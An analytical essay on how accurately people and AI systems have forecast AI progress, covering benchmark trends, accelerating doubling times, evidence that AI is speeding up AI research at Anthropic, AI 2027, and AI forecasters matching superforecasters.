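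But Todd forecast 32%, well below either figure, so reading percentages linearly can't have been his only mistake. He must also have expected progress to slow down. He had some reason to, because OpenAI had announced a score of 24% for o3 in December 2024. A forecaster who counted that score would have seen no improvement by the following August, so the trend depended on whether the announcement was included in the data.

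His other explanation is that he expected a return to the older trend. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the two trends. That figure was a poor description of what he believed, because if progress will follow either a slow path or a fast one, the point halfway between them is one of the less likely outcomes. A forecaster in that position would do better to give both figures, with a probability for each.

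Participants in the 2022 tournament had the same argument. Some teams pointed out that recent progress was impressive and faster than predicted. Others replied that this gave the recent past too much weight relative to the longer view. The second group's advice failed for AI because reasoning models and the training behind them, which had caused the unusual years, were still driving progress. The advice is good on most subjects, since a run of unusual years often ends.

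AI researchers, too, seem to have been slow to adjust. Their median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Good forecasters should not be able to predict which way new evidence will move their forecast, because if they could, they should have moved it already. Three revisions in the same direction could be chance, but the 17-year shift between the 2022 and 2024 surveys suggests that researchers had earlier given too little weight to evidence that was already available. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but language models had been improving for years before it.

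Forecasters were also overconfident. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Nicholas Carlini (2025) asked readers 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, many of which called for a 90% interval. One was what percentage of human competitors the best AI would outperform in a programming contest. Readers could give a range as wide as 0% to 100%, but no possible answer fell within more than half of their intervals. The intervals were therefore too narrow whatever the correct answer turns out to be, since about 90% of well-calibrated intervals would contain it.

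Carlini found the same overconfidence among readers who expected AI to take everyone's job and readers who thought it a passing fad, so the result does not show which way his readers were wrong. They were also volunteers with nothing at stake. The expert panel hints at how large the problem is among people who take more trouble. Tetlock and Karger split the total variance in the panel's forecasts into each expert's stated uncertainty and the disagreement between experts, and each accounted for about half. Measured in standard deviations, the typical expert's stated uncertainty was therefore only about 70% as wide as that of someone who listened to all the experts and did not know whom to believe.

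### Evidence on the other side

Some earlier forecasts of AI progress were too high. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In a 2016 review for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser found that such optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973, although later writers have exaggerated how common it was. A forecaster who looked at the record in 1985 would have concluded that experts expect too much progress. The recent record, in which experts have expected too little, covers only about five years and one family of technologies, so the pattern might not hold for the next five years.

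Researchers have also predicted some dates well. In a 2023 review in the magazine *Asterisk*, Scott Alexander checked the dates that AI researchers had given for milestones in the 2016 survey and found them about right on the whole. This is compatible with the miss in mathematics, because the dates can be about right on average while some are wrong by decades, for the same reason that benchmark averages are easier to predict than individual tasks.

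Many forecasts by company leaders have not come true by the dates they gave. Elon Musk said in December 2024 that AI would probably be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss, along with Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton's about radiologists. It had settled five forecasts by September 2026, and the only one that came true was that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad.

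That is far from Todd's view that the leaders were only slightly too optimistic, mostly because the two score forecasts differently. The ledger scores a forecast that comes true a year late the same as one that never comes true. It also covers only five predictions, and they are the most prominent ones rather than a fair sample. Todd's approach is more informative about the pace of progress, but the ledger's is closer to what matters for someone who hired or fired people based on a forecast date.

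The choice of questions also affects how accurate forecasters appear. Most of the forecasts that turned out too low were about benchmarks. An analysis of a Metaculus tournament on AI, published by Open Philanthropy, found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated compute, measures of research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Participants in AI Digest's survey overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Someone who scored only questions like these would conclude that forecasters had done well or had slightly overrated AI.

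Scoring long-range forecasts early creates a further bias. Suppose researchers give perfectly calibrated dates for a hundred milestones, most of them decades away. After two years, a few milestones will have happened, all far earlier than their median dates, but the ones that will be late cannot be scored yet. The forecast of 2054 could be scored in 2026 only because the milestone came early. A fair test would compare the number of milestones the researchers expected by 2026 with the number that happened.

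Forecasts of AGI are even harder to score, because people may not agree on whether it has arrived. The expert panel tried to avoid this problem by asking its members what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had matched a given description of "rapid". The average answer was 23%. The paper at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but if everyone expects the panel to split, the answer can be 23% even when nobody thinks the chance is 23%. *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute corrected the wording after readers objected. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting, and the scores so far do little to remedy it. In the 2022 tournament, for example, accuracy on the short-range questions had no significant correlation with people's views about long-term risks.

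### Comparing rates, levels and next steps

Forecasts of rates have had the smallest errors. Responses to AI Digest's survey implied that AI revenue would double every 6.8 months, but it doubled every 5.3. Cotra's median forecast for 2026 implied that time horizons would double every 5.7 months, but METR later reported a doubling time of 3.6 months. These forecasts overestimated the doubling times by factors of about 1.3 and 1.6.

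Errors of that size matter little over a few months but add up over years, so forecasts of performance levels have been accurate only at short range. The median forecast for FrontierMath, made a year ahead, was off by less than one percentage point. The expert panel's five-year forecast was a level that models passed in about one year.

Forecasts of next steps have the worst record, partly because they looked further ahead. AI researchers in 2024 would surely have done badly at forecasting FrontierMath scores for 2054 too, had they been asked. AI Digest's survey allows a fairer comparison, because the same people forecast both kinds of outcome a year ahead. Their error on the benchmarks was a third of what it would have been if they had assumed no change, but on OpenAI's risk ratings they did no better than answering 50% every time.

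Most of the dramatic developments that could happen in a given year don't, so forecasters who give each one a low probability usually score well, as the algorithm that predicted no change did in the 2022 tournament. But they score badly on the few that do happen. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 4% chance to each of fifty possible breakthroughs next year. On average two will happen, and the forecaster will have called each of them very unlikely. The actual number may be far from two, because breakthroughs in AI are not independent. One better model can bring a dozen within weeks, as happened in mathematics in the autumn of 2026 after years with none.

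## What happens to a trend when AI speeds up AI research?

People did nearly all the research behind the AI trends of the past decade, so a curve fitted to those years shows how fast human researchers improved AI as their compute grew. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company now delegates a growing share of AI development to AI. If each new model speeds up the research, the old doubling time may stop being a good guide. In the extreme case, called *recursive self-improvement*, an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help.

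A technology can contribute to its own production without breaking a trend. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* calls this weak recursion. For example, engineers have long used computers to design computer chips, and the Moore's law trend already includes the benefit. Extrapolating the trend goes wrong when the size of the contribution changes.

### Doublings that get shorter

Suppose that a measure of AI ability doubles in four months, and that each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings take 4 months, 3.6 months, 3.24 months and so on. The first n of them take

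4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 40 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

This total stays below 40 months however large n is, so infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. No real quantity can grow like that, so the formula must fail before then, but it might fail very late. If it still held after 36 months, a time horizon that started at 16 hours would be more than 30,000 working years.

The outcome depends heavily on how quickly the doublings shrink:

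| Time elapsed | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each takes 5% less time | Each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8-fold | 9-fold | 10-fold |
| 24 months | 64-fold | 124-fold | 415-fold |
| 36 months | 512-fold | 3,200-fold | 3.8 million-fold |

After a year, the fastest path is only about 30% above the slowest, while METR's interval for a single model often spans a factor of four or more. A forecaster who didn't know the initial doubling time would find the paths even harder to tell apart. A steady exponential that doubles every three and a half months stays within 11% of the fastest path for the first year and meets it at the end of that year, but the two differ almost fourfold by the end of the second.

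Growth can also accelerate without any feedback. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the overall rate rose as Anthropic became a larger share of the total. That shift can't raise the overall rate above tenfold unless Anthropic itself speeds up.

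### When feedback sustains itself

When AI speeds up AI research, the research doesn't necessarily keep accelerating. Wu (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, models this feedback as a set of loops. In one loop, better AI does more research, which produces better algorithms, which produce better AI. Each link has an *elasticity*, the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1%. The strength of the loop is the product of its elasticities.

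If the product is 0.5, an initial improvement of 10% leads to a further 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, and the effect dies away after a total improvement of about 20%. If the product is above 1, each round is larger than the last, and the acceleration sustains itself until something else limits it. Wu's rough calculation from existing data suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough for this, though they seem to be getting stronger.

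AI could therefore double the pace of its own development without any runaway growth. Forecasts based on the old trend would still be badly wrong within a couple of years.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence on how much AI has sped up its own development. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for eleven weeks, from August to October. METR examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute and Anthropic employees' use of AI, and held about fifteen interviews.

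METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true rate were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

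That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

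METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. It also reported that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, and that most of the benefit came from AI helping people.

Readers cannot check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a response reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave everyone else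 relying on METR's judgment about a matter on which its own staff disagreed.

Even if the estimate is right, doubling times may not keep getting shorter. One year at about twice the old pace could reflect a single lasting increase in the growth rate, like the one in 2024, or the start of a continuing acceleration. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, but the published data aren't enough to tell which is happening.

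### What specialists had expected

The result surprised many people who study the subject. Zvi notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. They had thought a large one would be difficult because returns diminish and progress depends on compute. Zvi also notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

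Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 when it released Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report. Before that, it had published a survey in which staff reported that Mythos made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked exactly what the survey question had been and how long people had spent answering it. These doubts were reasonable, because people often misjudge how much a tool speeds them up, but anyone who ignored the survey altogether would have been less prepared for METR's finding.

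### How much faster would researchers have to be?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who did not work on METR's report, explains why in three steps:

1. Progress comes from both better software and more training compute. If compute grows at its old rate, software has to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. If software used to supply half of progress, for example, it has to improve three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
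2. Better software requires experiments as well as researchers' work. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments does not grow any faster, the speed-up in researchers' work has to be the square of the speed-up in software, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so researchers need a growing speed-up just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for the present is ten times.

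A tenfold speed-up here means each researcher does ten days' work in a day, which is much more than having ten assistants. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold. Kwa (2026) instead uses Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He concludes that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' productivity, if a line of code is worth as much as before. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

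A tenfold speed-up is hard to reconcile with the evidence from OpenAI, where agents working alone still failed at most of the longer research tasks in October. Anthropic's agents may be better, and people can get a lot of help from an agent that often fails. But something else may also have contributed to the acceleration, in which case researchers did not need to become ten times faster.

### The case for spending and other inputs

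One candidate is compute for experiments. METR was confident that faster growth in *training* compute had not caused the acceleration, but a company also uses a great deal of compute to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula of Greenblatt's:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Under this formula, doubling the pace of software progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour if research compute stays on its old path. If compute rises in proportion to labour, doubling both is enough. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand its research compute in this way, since faster researchers need more experiments. Allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

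The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano have also proposed an explanation based on spending and other inputs. Hyperdimensional mentions sceptics who point out that Anthropic's spending on compute seems to be growing faster than its models' capabilities. If so, each further gain costs more than the last, as it would with diminishing returns.

These explanations partly depend on what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought more research compute because AI had made its researchers faster, then AI caused the purchase too, and METR's 80% and Tadepalli's figure of less than half could describe the same events. For a forecaster, the explanations differ mainly in what would stop the acceleration. If it depends on buying ever more compute, it will slow down when investors stop paying or chips run short, but those limits matter less if it depends mainly on better AI researchers.

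Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* lists other possible explanations for the faster pace, including a one-time jump, a shift of compute towards reinforcement learning, tuning to the metrics and saturated benchmarks. The first two would make it temporary, and tuning would exaggerate it. Saturation is a less convincing explanation, because it usually makes progress look slower than it is.

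### What could slow the feedback

Compute will limit progress if researchers' work cannot replace experiments. Economists call two inputs *substitutes* if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and *complements* if each is of little use without the other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether compute and researchers' work are substitutes or complements. They were substitutes in one version of the model and complements in the other, which also accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments. The historical data are therefore consistent with both a severe compute bottleneck and almost none.

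Some experiments also take a fixed amount of time, however fast the researchers are. Suppose researchers spend 30% of a project waiting for training runs that nobody can shorten. If AI makes the rest of the project ten times faster, the whole project goes only about 2.7 times faster. Even if the rest took no time at all, the project would go only about 3.3 times faster. Researchers can reduce the waiting by testing ideas on small models, but Lourie and colleagues found that forecasts from small models became unreliable for models more than about ten times larger, so someone eventually has to run the large experiment.

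Research judgment, such as knowing which ideas are worth testing, may be a more serious limit for now. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In about two years, volunteers cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that each further 1% reduction took a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work, and most of that time went into ideas that failed.

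METR then gave six AI models the already optimised program and up to $10,000 each to improve it. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 improved it by about 1% and 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, but that many were not very original. At budgets above about $3,300, people got more improvement for the money than the best model did. This is evidence that judgment was a limit, but weaker evidence that it still is, because newer models have come out since.

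Diminishing returns could stop the feedback even if AI had excellent judgment, because the remaining ideas might be too hard to find. METR saw no evidence that diminishing returns, or limits on compute or data, would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as new information arrived, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. Many AI forecasts also look much further ahead than 12 months.

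### AI 2027 and its successors

*AI 2027* is the best-known attempt to forecast this feedback in detail. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. In the scenario, an AI company uses each of its models to build the next. By January 2027 its best model has tripled the pace of algorithmic progress. In March the company has AI that codes better than any person, but the pace rises only to about four times the original, because coding is just one part of research. By the autumn AI has taken over the rest of the research and makes roughly a year's worth of progress every week.

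The dates depend heavily on how long a time horizon AI needs before it can take over coding completely, and on whether each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last. If it does, AI would reach even an enormous horizon only a little later than a modest one.

By the authors' count, actual progress has been 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the superhuman coder the scenario predicts for March 2027 would arrive between about May 2027 and January 2028. This calculation assumes the scenario is right about how much AI speeds up AI research. If that feedback is weaker than expected, progress will not stay at a fixed percentage of the predicted pace.

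The group has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Its December 2025 model put full automation of coding about three years later than the previous model had, mostly because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. Later updates moved the dates earlier again, and Naam describes the recent ones as projecting a technological singularity fairly soon. METR's finding suggests that AI can speed up research a great deal while people still direct the work, which is evidence against the December model's assumption that AI would help less before full automation.

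Zvi thinks METR's result puts events several months ahead of *AI 2027*. The overall pace could still be slower than in the scenario, because models could be less capable than it predicted and still speed up research more than it assumed. Cotra calculates that doubling the overall pace requires software to improve about two to three times as fast, and the scenario did not reach a factor of three until January 2027. But the comparison is misleading if spending caused much of the acceleration, because the scenario's factor measures only the help from AI.

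Simply extrapolating from METR's figure gives much more dramatic results. By that figure, Anthropic made about two years of progress, at the old rate, in the past 12 months. If the pace doubles again after every two-year step, the next step takes six months, the one after that takes three, and infinitely many steps fit into a year. Cotra also notes that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. The calculation has the same weakness as the earlier 40-month calculation, and it is based on only one observed doubling of the pace.

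### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra summarises it, meeting the threshold requires Anthropic to observe *or expect* progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly be due to AI. In a securities filing shortly before METR's report, the company said it might imminently meet this threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November 2026, it said it had done so. It based this decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from its current models, according to the filing.

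METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Cotra thought the company had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration before it said so.

There is good reason to consider expectations as well as measurements. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 extends well below and well above the required doubling, so measurements alone could not have settled whether Anthropic had reached it. Narrowing the interval would take more months of data, and if the acceleration is real, models would improve unusually fast during those months. A company that waited for proof might then have to decide about models much more capable than the ones the threshold was meant to cover.

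The disadvantage is that a company can adjust an expectation more easily than a measurement, in whichever direction suits it. Outsiders could check for this if Anthropic stated in advance what index score it expected from its next model and when, then published the result. METR saw the company's forecasts for a future model, but Anthropic redacted the details.

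## How do forecasters and planners allow for change they cannot foresee?

Forecasters can allow for surprises by spreading their probabilities over more possibilities, and planners can look for policies that would have tolerable results in many futures.

### Mixing trends

When several trends fit the same data, a forecaster can give each one a probability and combine the results. Statisticians call this a *mixture*. Suppose the best time horizon is 16 hours, and a forecaster thinks it equally likely to double every 7 months or every 3.6 months. In a year it would be about 53 hours on the slow trend and 161 hours on the fast one. To allow for noise, the forecaster puts a 90% interval around each figure, from half the figure to double it.

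A single trend halfway between the two, like the compromises Todd made in his forecasts, gives a horizon of about 92 hours. With the same allowance for noise, the chance of a horizon above 200 hours is about 3% under this compromise. Under the mixture it is 15%, because the fast trend alone gives 30%. Someone who thinks either trend could hold but reports the compromise understates the chance of such a long horizon by a factor of almost five.

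The data are often not enough to determine how much weight each trend deserves, as Jonas Moss found with METR's time horizons. Forecasters then have to choose the weights in another way, such as by judging whether the cause of the recent speed-up will last. A forecast that mixes several trends also leaves out any trend that nobody has thought of.

### Leaving room for a jump

A forecaster can also add a yearly chance that something will break the trend altogether. If the chance is 2% a year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one jump in five years is

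1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

The chance of a jump hardly moves the median forecast, but it matters for the interval. If a forecaster's 90% intervals for five years ahead are right whenever there is no jump and wrong whenever there is one, they will contain the answer only about 81% of the time.

The 2% figure is a judgment. AI Impacts' long-run average of one very large jump per trend per thousand years would give only a 0.5% chance over five years, but the modern rate may be much higher. Smaller jumps are also more common, so the forecaster has to specify how big a jump counts.

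It is also hard to get credit for such a forecast. Nuño Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* considers a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. Until it happens, a forecaster who says 2% has a worse record than one who says 0%, and there is an 82% chance that it won't happen in the first ten years. Even if it happens once in fifty years, their Brier scores, where lower is better, will barely differ. The forecaster who said 2% every year has a total score of 0.98, and the one who said 0% has a total of 1. A logarithmic score would separate them sharply, since it gives an infinite penalty for assigning 0% to an event that then happens.

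### Short questions and frequent updates

Forecasters learn little from a question that takes twenty years to resolve. They can instead look for questions that resolve within months and whose answers depend on who is right about the long run.

In the example with two trends, the horizon after six months would be about 29 hours on the slow trend and 51 on the fast one. If METR then measured 51 hours, the forecaster should raise the probability of the fast trend from 50% to about 71%. One such result is far from conclusive, and it would be even weaker evidence with the very wide intervals that METR has reported for some recent models. Agreement among several independent measures would be stronger evidence.

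Forecasters can also update too often. Ajeya Cotra hastily revised a forecast for 2026 on Planned Obsolescence, and the original now looks better than the revision.

Sempere suggests that people who forecast the next few months learn that things change more slowly than they expect. This habit helps with short-range questions but may mislead them on long-range ones, and they may not notice that they have acquired it.

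### Reasoning from the difficulty of the task

Past scores help little when AI cannot yet do a task at all. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks AI can already do to some extent. For tasks it cannot yet do, he recommends asking how hard the task is and what computation and data a machine would need to learn it.

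Erdil gives several examples of people who assumed that future AI would be a better version of the AI they knew. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that computers could do only what a programmer could specify in advance. Deep learning removed that limit within a few years. Economists then described AI as a machine for making cheap predictions, shortly before it started to write essays and produce pictures. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do, which did not mention programming, mathematics, image generation or answering questions.

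Erdil makes the same complaint about a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. The estimate assumes that language models could affect about 20% of tasks, that automation would be profitable for 23% of those, and that it would cut the cost of each by about 15%. Erdil thinks this is reasonable for a slightly better version of existing language models, but objects that it leaves out every task that AI will learn to do during those ten years.

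Erdil's alternative starts from the human brain, which shows that a physical system can do these tasks with limited resources. The brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a 30-year-old has lived about a billion seconds, so learning to do what an adult does should take no more than about 10²⁴ operations. Developers passed that figure around 2023. They often have enough data too, so Erdil thinks the missing piece is a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

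Evolution found such an algorithm, and physical limits mean it used at most about 10⁴⁵ operations. Erdil estimates that AI developers had used a total of between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations by early 2025 and would multiply that total by a thousand by 2030. He assumes that the amount needed is equally likely to fall within each power of ten between that total and 10⁴⁵. Starting from 10³⁰, developers would cover three of the fifteen remaining powers of ten by 2030, which gives them a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this because the model may be wrong, but says the true figure should be significantly higher than 10% because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

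The result depends heavily on the upper limit. If evolution's search had needed only 10³⁶ operations, the same calculation would give 50% instead of 20%. Sarma and colleagues note that the calculation may not do much to change the views of people who start with different beliefs about such quantities, which is understandable given how uncertain they are.

The method may be better at predicting the order in which abilities arrive. Evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to refine sight and movement, but very little time to refine scientific reasoning. Erdil therefore expected scientific work to be more exposed to automation than a well-known study of language models had suggested. The breakthroughs in mathematics in 2026 fit this expectation, though his argument did not include a date for them.

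### Sempere's other objections

Sempere belongs to the forecasting group Samotsvety, and many of his objections are to the questions forecasters ask. He looked at a Metaculus tournament on AI and found questions about software's future contribution to American GDP and how many papers researchers would post on language processing by 2030. It is hard to think of a decision that depends on either. Someone deciding whether to start a company, by contrast, can use forecasts of how often similar companies succeed and how much their founders earn.

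Forecasters could ask questions closer to a decision, such as whether a particular line of safety research will work, or whether a funder will later think a grant was worthwhile. Sempere admits that these would be worse forecasting questions in some ways, because it is harder to define what counts as a yes.

Vague terms cause trouble even for questions that sound technical. Misha Yagudin knew of at least five definitions of human-level AI in use. Computation per dollar is hard to measure if a company raises a billion dollars from a chip maker and a cloud provider and then pays the money back to them for chips and data centres, because the real cost of the chips is unclear. The share of work that machines have automated is also hard to define. For example, a portable music player gives people another way to hear music, but it does not automate a concert hall.

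Some of the most important questions, such as whether AI will permanently take power away from humanity, resolve too late to be useful. Prizes for accurate forecasts don't help much with these. If a question asks whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth, a forecaster who cares about the prize has a reason to lean towards "no", because the prize would be worth little if the answer were "yes".

Sempere's deepest objection is that updating on evidence works only if the forecaster has already thought of the true hypothesis. He suspects that in AI they often haven't, and points out that observers in general failed to foresee the rise of large language models. He still thinks forecasting does reasonably well compared with alternatives such as books, think-tank reports and trusting famous intellectuals.

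His worry about long-range questions has some support. In 2015 the psychologist Philip Tetlock wrote that there was no evidence anyone could forecast politics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious and the occasional lucky hit. But a later study, which Sempere also cites, found that experts had an average Brier score of 0.07 (0 is perfect) on political questions 25 years ahead, though those questions were about quantities that change more slowly than AI does.

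### AI systems as forecasters

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters were still somewhat more accurate than the best language models. It noted that the statistician Nate Silver had said this would change in 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen had said one or two.

Cowen's prediction came true early. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own test. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, discards what is irrelevant or out of date, and combines forecasts from several language models. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters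 were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance 41% of the time.

On 5 September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a four-month contest in forecasting world events. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning system, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

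Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the claim of parity. The company sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but some of its points are good. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would do on today's questions. Those superforecasters also worked largely alone, although teams usually do better. The institute itself says its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

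Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. ForecastBench gives them the current price on some questions, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten those prices by August. The 527 include the superforecasters, so the result shows that market prices are hard to beat, not that the humans were better than the AI systems.

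Metaculus provides a more current comparison, because its professional forecasters answer the same new questions as the AI systems. In a February press release, the company projected that AI models would overtake the professionals by mid-2027 (Metaculus, 2026). In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The last gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. But individual professionals still took the top four places, and a team of all 274 AI systems lost by 12 points, so adding more systems did not help.

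The newsletter Telling the Future (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, calls tournament results like these "more like exhibition results" than those of strict contests. But bad luck or bad design is unlikely to have skewed all of them in the same direction, and parity on short-range questions is now the best reading of the evidence.

According to the Hindustan Times article, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Even if AI never gets any more accurate, a planner can therefore ask hundreds of questions about a policy instead of two or three.

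### What the contests do not test

Most of those questions would be *conditional*, asking what will happen if someone takes a particular action. Scott Alexander writes on his blog Astral Codex Ten that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement, but thought AI was still worse than the best superforecasters at this.

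Planners need to know what effect a decision would have, and even a perfect conditional forecast may not show this. Suppose that governments usually delay the release of new AI models after a serious accident, when the risk of another one is high. Accidents would then be more common after delays, even if each delay made them less likely. A forecaster asked how many accidents will happen if the government orders a delay would correctly give a high number, and the planner might wrongly conclude that delays cause accidents.

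One remedy is to make the conditions more detailed and compare cases that differ only in whether the government orders a delay. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human team but not for an AI system. At least one company does something like this, but nobody has published a study of how well it works. This is hard to test because history happens only once, so researchers can't observe what the other choice would have led to. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

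Long-range forecasts by AI are also untested, because good AI forecasters have not existed long enough. Researchers can test a model on past events instead, but it may have read about them in training. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites this problem as a reason to distrust earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters.

Human and AI forecasters have both done badly at predicting AI progress. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 the best of both gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. AI solved one in September. The experts he spoke to said that telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress does not fix the problem, because the forecaster just raises all its estimates without working out what would follow.

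### Is the remaining error in the forecaster or in the world?

The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where p is the stated probability and q is the true chance. A forecaster can reduce the first term to zero by making p equal q, but no forecast can reduce the second. If the better of two teams has a 60% chance of winning, a forecaster who says 60% can expect to score 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

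Daniel Reeves thinks that most questions people care about are like this. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he describes a study he co-wrote on film revenues, American football and baseball, in which prediction markets beat very simple statistical models by only a tiny margin. He compares most forecasting to predicting next month's weather. He expects AI to become only slightly better than people at such forecasting, but far better at most other things.

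Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sport is a bad guide because leagues try to make it unpredictable, capping salaries and sharing out new players to keep the teams equal. In the sports data, markets beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.04 Brier points. Metaculus' professionals beat it by 0.13 on their own questions, which are mostly about geopolitics. Those questions can be much easier than predicting a match between good teams, since anyone who follows the news can be nearly certain, for example, that the United States won't bomb Canada next month.

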